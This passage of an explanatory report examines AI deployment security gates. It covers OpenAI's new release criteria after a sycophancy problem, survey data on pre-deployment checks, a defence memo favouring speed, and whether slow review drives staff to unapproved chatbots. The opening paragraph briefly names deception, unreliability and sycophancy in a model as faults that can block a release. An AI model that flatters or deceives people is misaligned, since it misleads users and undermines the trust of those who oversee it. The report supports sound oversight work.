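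OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had given this update little publicity because it expected the change to be minor.

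### How common are these gates?

Surveys suggest that many organisations now have some kind of check. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, is the most widely quoted, and it compares its results with those of *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025). The other main source is *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), which summarises a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security. Google paid for that survey and helped write the questions.

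| Survey | Conducted | Respondents | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2025 edition | September to October 2024 | 321 leaders in several fields | 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | August to October 2025 | 804 in 92 countries, including 316 CISOs | 64% had such a process |
| Cloud Security Alliance and Google Cloud | Summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | 73% were neutral or lacked confidence in their organisation's ability to carry out a security strategy for AI |

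The rise from 37% to 64% is too large to be due to chance. But the two editions surveyed separate groups, the second more than twice the size of the first, so part of the rise may come from differences in who answered.

The World Economic Forum asked whether an organisation has "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". A company could truthfully say yes if somebody sends the vendor a questionnaire and files the reply, even if nobody tests the tool, a bad result wouldn't stop its deployment, and no single person has to sign off. OpenAI in April 2025 and CrowdStrike in July 2024 could both have answered yes about their own releases.

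Most CISOs in the IANS survey had an AI policy but had not tested their AI systems, which hints at the difference between having a process and testing for attacks. The IANS respondents were a different group answering a different question, so the two sets of figures can't be subtracted from each other. They are consistent with most organisations having a process and most of those processes including no attack tests.

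In the 2026 edition, 40% of organisations said they review their AI tools periodically, and 24% said they assess them once. If that is accurate, about six in ten organisations would have no scheduled review to catch a retrained model or a supplier's new one. Even a periodic review may come months after the change.

The Cloud Security Alliance also asked about people's main worries. Data exposure came first with 52%, while 12% named damage to a model's integrity and 10% named data poisoning. People who worry most about leaks may still test for poisoning, but a review tends to cover what its designers worry about. The 73% figure in the table is also easy to misread because it combines people who have no strong opinion with people who have real doubts.

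Interviews better show what lies behind the answers, though the main studies are now dated. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. That was before ChatGPT, and better tools exist today. In 2023, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why companies so rarely defend their models against attack. They found that people had little institutional motivation or training, could not judge the risk, and worked in organisations that rewarded other goals. Of these findings, the one about organisational rewards is the least likely to be out of date.

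All of this evidence is self-reported, and a company's report that it has a check doesn't show that the check works. To measure how well gates work, a researcher would have to submit models with known faults to a sample of real gates and count how many get through. A company can test its own gate the same way. The bank could submit a deliberately weakened fraud model for review twice a year, with only the CISO and one engineer knowing, and make sure that it can't reach the live service.

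### The pressure to go faster

Speed was a motive in at least one of these failures, since CrowdStrike applied lighter checks to content updates so that it could release them quickly. The US Defense Department made speed official policy in January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department). It directs officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release and to treat this as a main criterion when buying models. It also lists authorizations to operate among the obstacles to remove, creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and argues that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

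There is a serious case for approving new models quickly, because an old model has weaknesses too and a newer one may fix them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refused far more forbidden cyber requests than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. A department that took a year to approve it would spend that year with the weaker model, while an adversary with fewer procedures would have the better one.

Thirty days is also long enough for a good deal of testing. Automated attacks on a language model take hours, and human experts could spend two weeks on theirs. Paperwork and waiting for a decision usually take up most of an authorization, and cutting them need not weaken the tests.

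If the tests have found a problem or have not finished by day 30, the deadline gives everybody a reason to call the result good enough. The waiver board makes this worse if it hears mainly from people who want an obstacle removed. The board could require a joint report from both sides, as Microsoft's old escalation procedure did. The department could also vary the deadline by use. A model that has passed only the automated tests might draft routine correspondence from day 30, while any use connected to weapons or intelligence would wait for the remaining tests.

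### Does slow review drive people to unapproved tools?

Another argument for speed is that staff will not wait. Suppose the 20 people who answer complaints at the shop want an AI tool that summarises long emails, but the security review takes eight weeks. Five of them start using free chatbots through their personal accounts, each pasting in 20 emails every working day. By the time the tool is approved, 4,000 customer emails have left the shop's control without an attack. A three-day review would have limited the number to 300.

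People use AI tools that their employers haven't provided. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. But the figure is old, Microsoft has a commercial interest because it sells AI tools to employers, and the survey doesn't show that slow reviews led people to bring their own. Some of those employers had no AI tools to review, and some staff would prefer their favourite chatbot even if an approved one arrived quickly.

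The Cloud Security Alliance's results point the other way, at least weakly. Among organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 46% reported early adoption of AI agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies. Clear rules may help people adopt new tools because they know what they are allowed to do, or large, well-funded organisations may simply be ahead on both policy and adoption. Either way, the figures don't support the idea that governance generally holds adoption back. The World Economic Forum, however, warns that too many controls can create friction.

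The argument also applies much more to some systems than to others. Anyone with a browser can find a substitute for the shop's assistant, but an employee can't connect a free online fraud model to the bank's payments. The equivalent risk at the bank is that an engineer copies a model to the server by hand because the queue is too long, which the signed manifest is meant to prevent.

Automated and tiered review addresses most of the complaint about delay. If low-risk requests get a decision within a day or two, few people have a reason to bypass review, and reviewers have more time for the other requests. It would have done less to prevent the failures above. Automatic checks passed both CrowdStrike's update and OpenAI's, and in OpenAI's case the reviewers who were partly right were those making slower, subjective judgments. Automation also would not have settled who could exempt GPT-4 Turbo.

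For the email tool, the shop could approve a limited version in the first week, with customers' names and addresses removed automatically and no access to the order system. Blocking the free chatbots is more likely to work after that, because staff will have an alternative. The shop should also record how long each request waits. If the average reaches several weeks, the CISO can assume some people in the queue have already found another tool.
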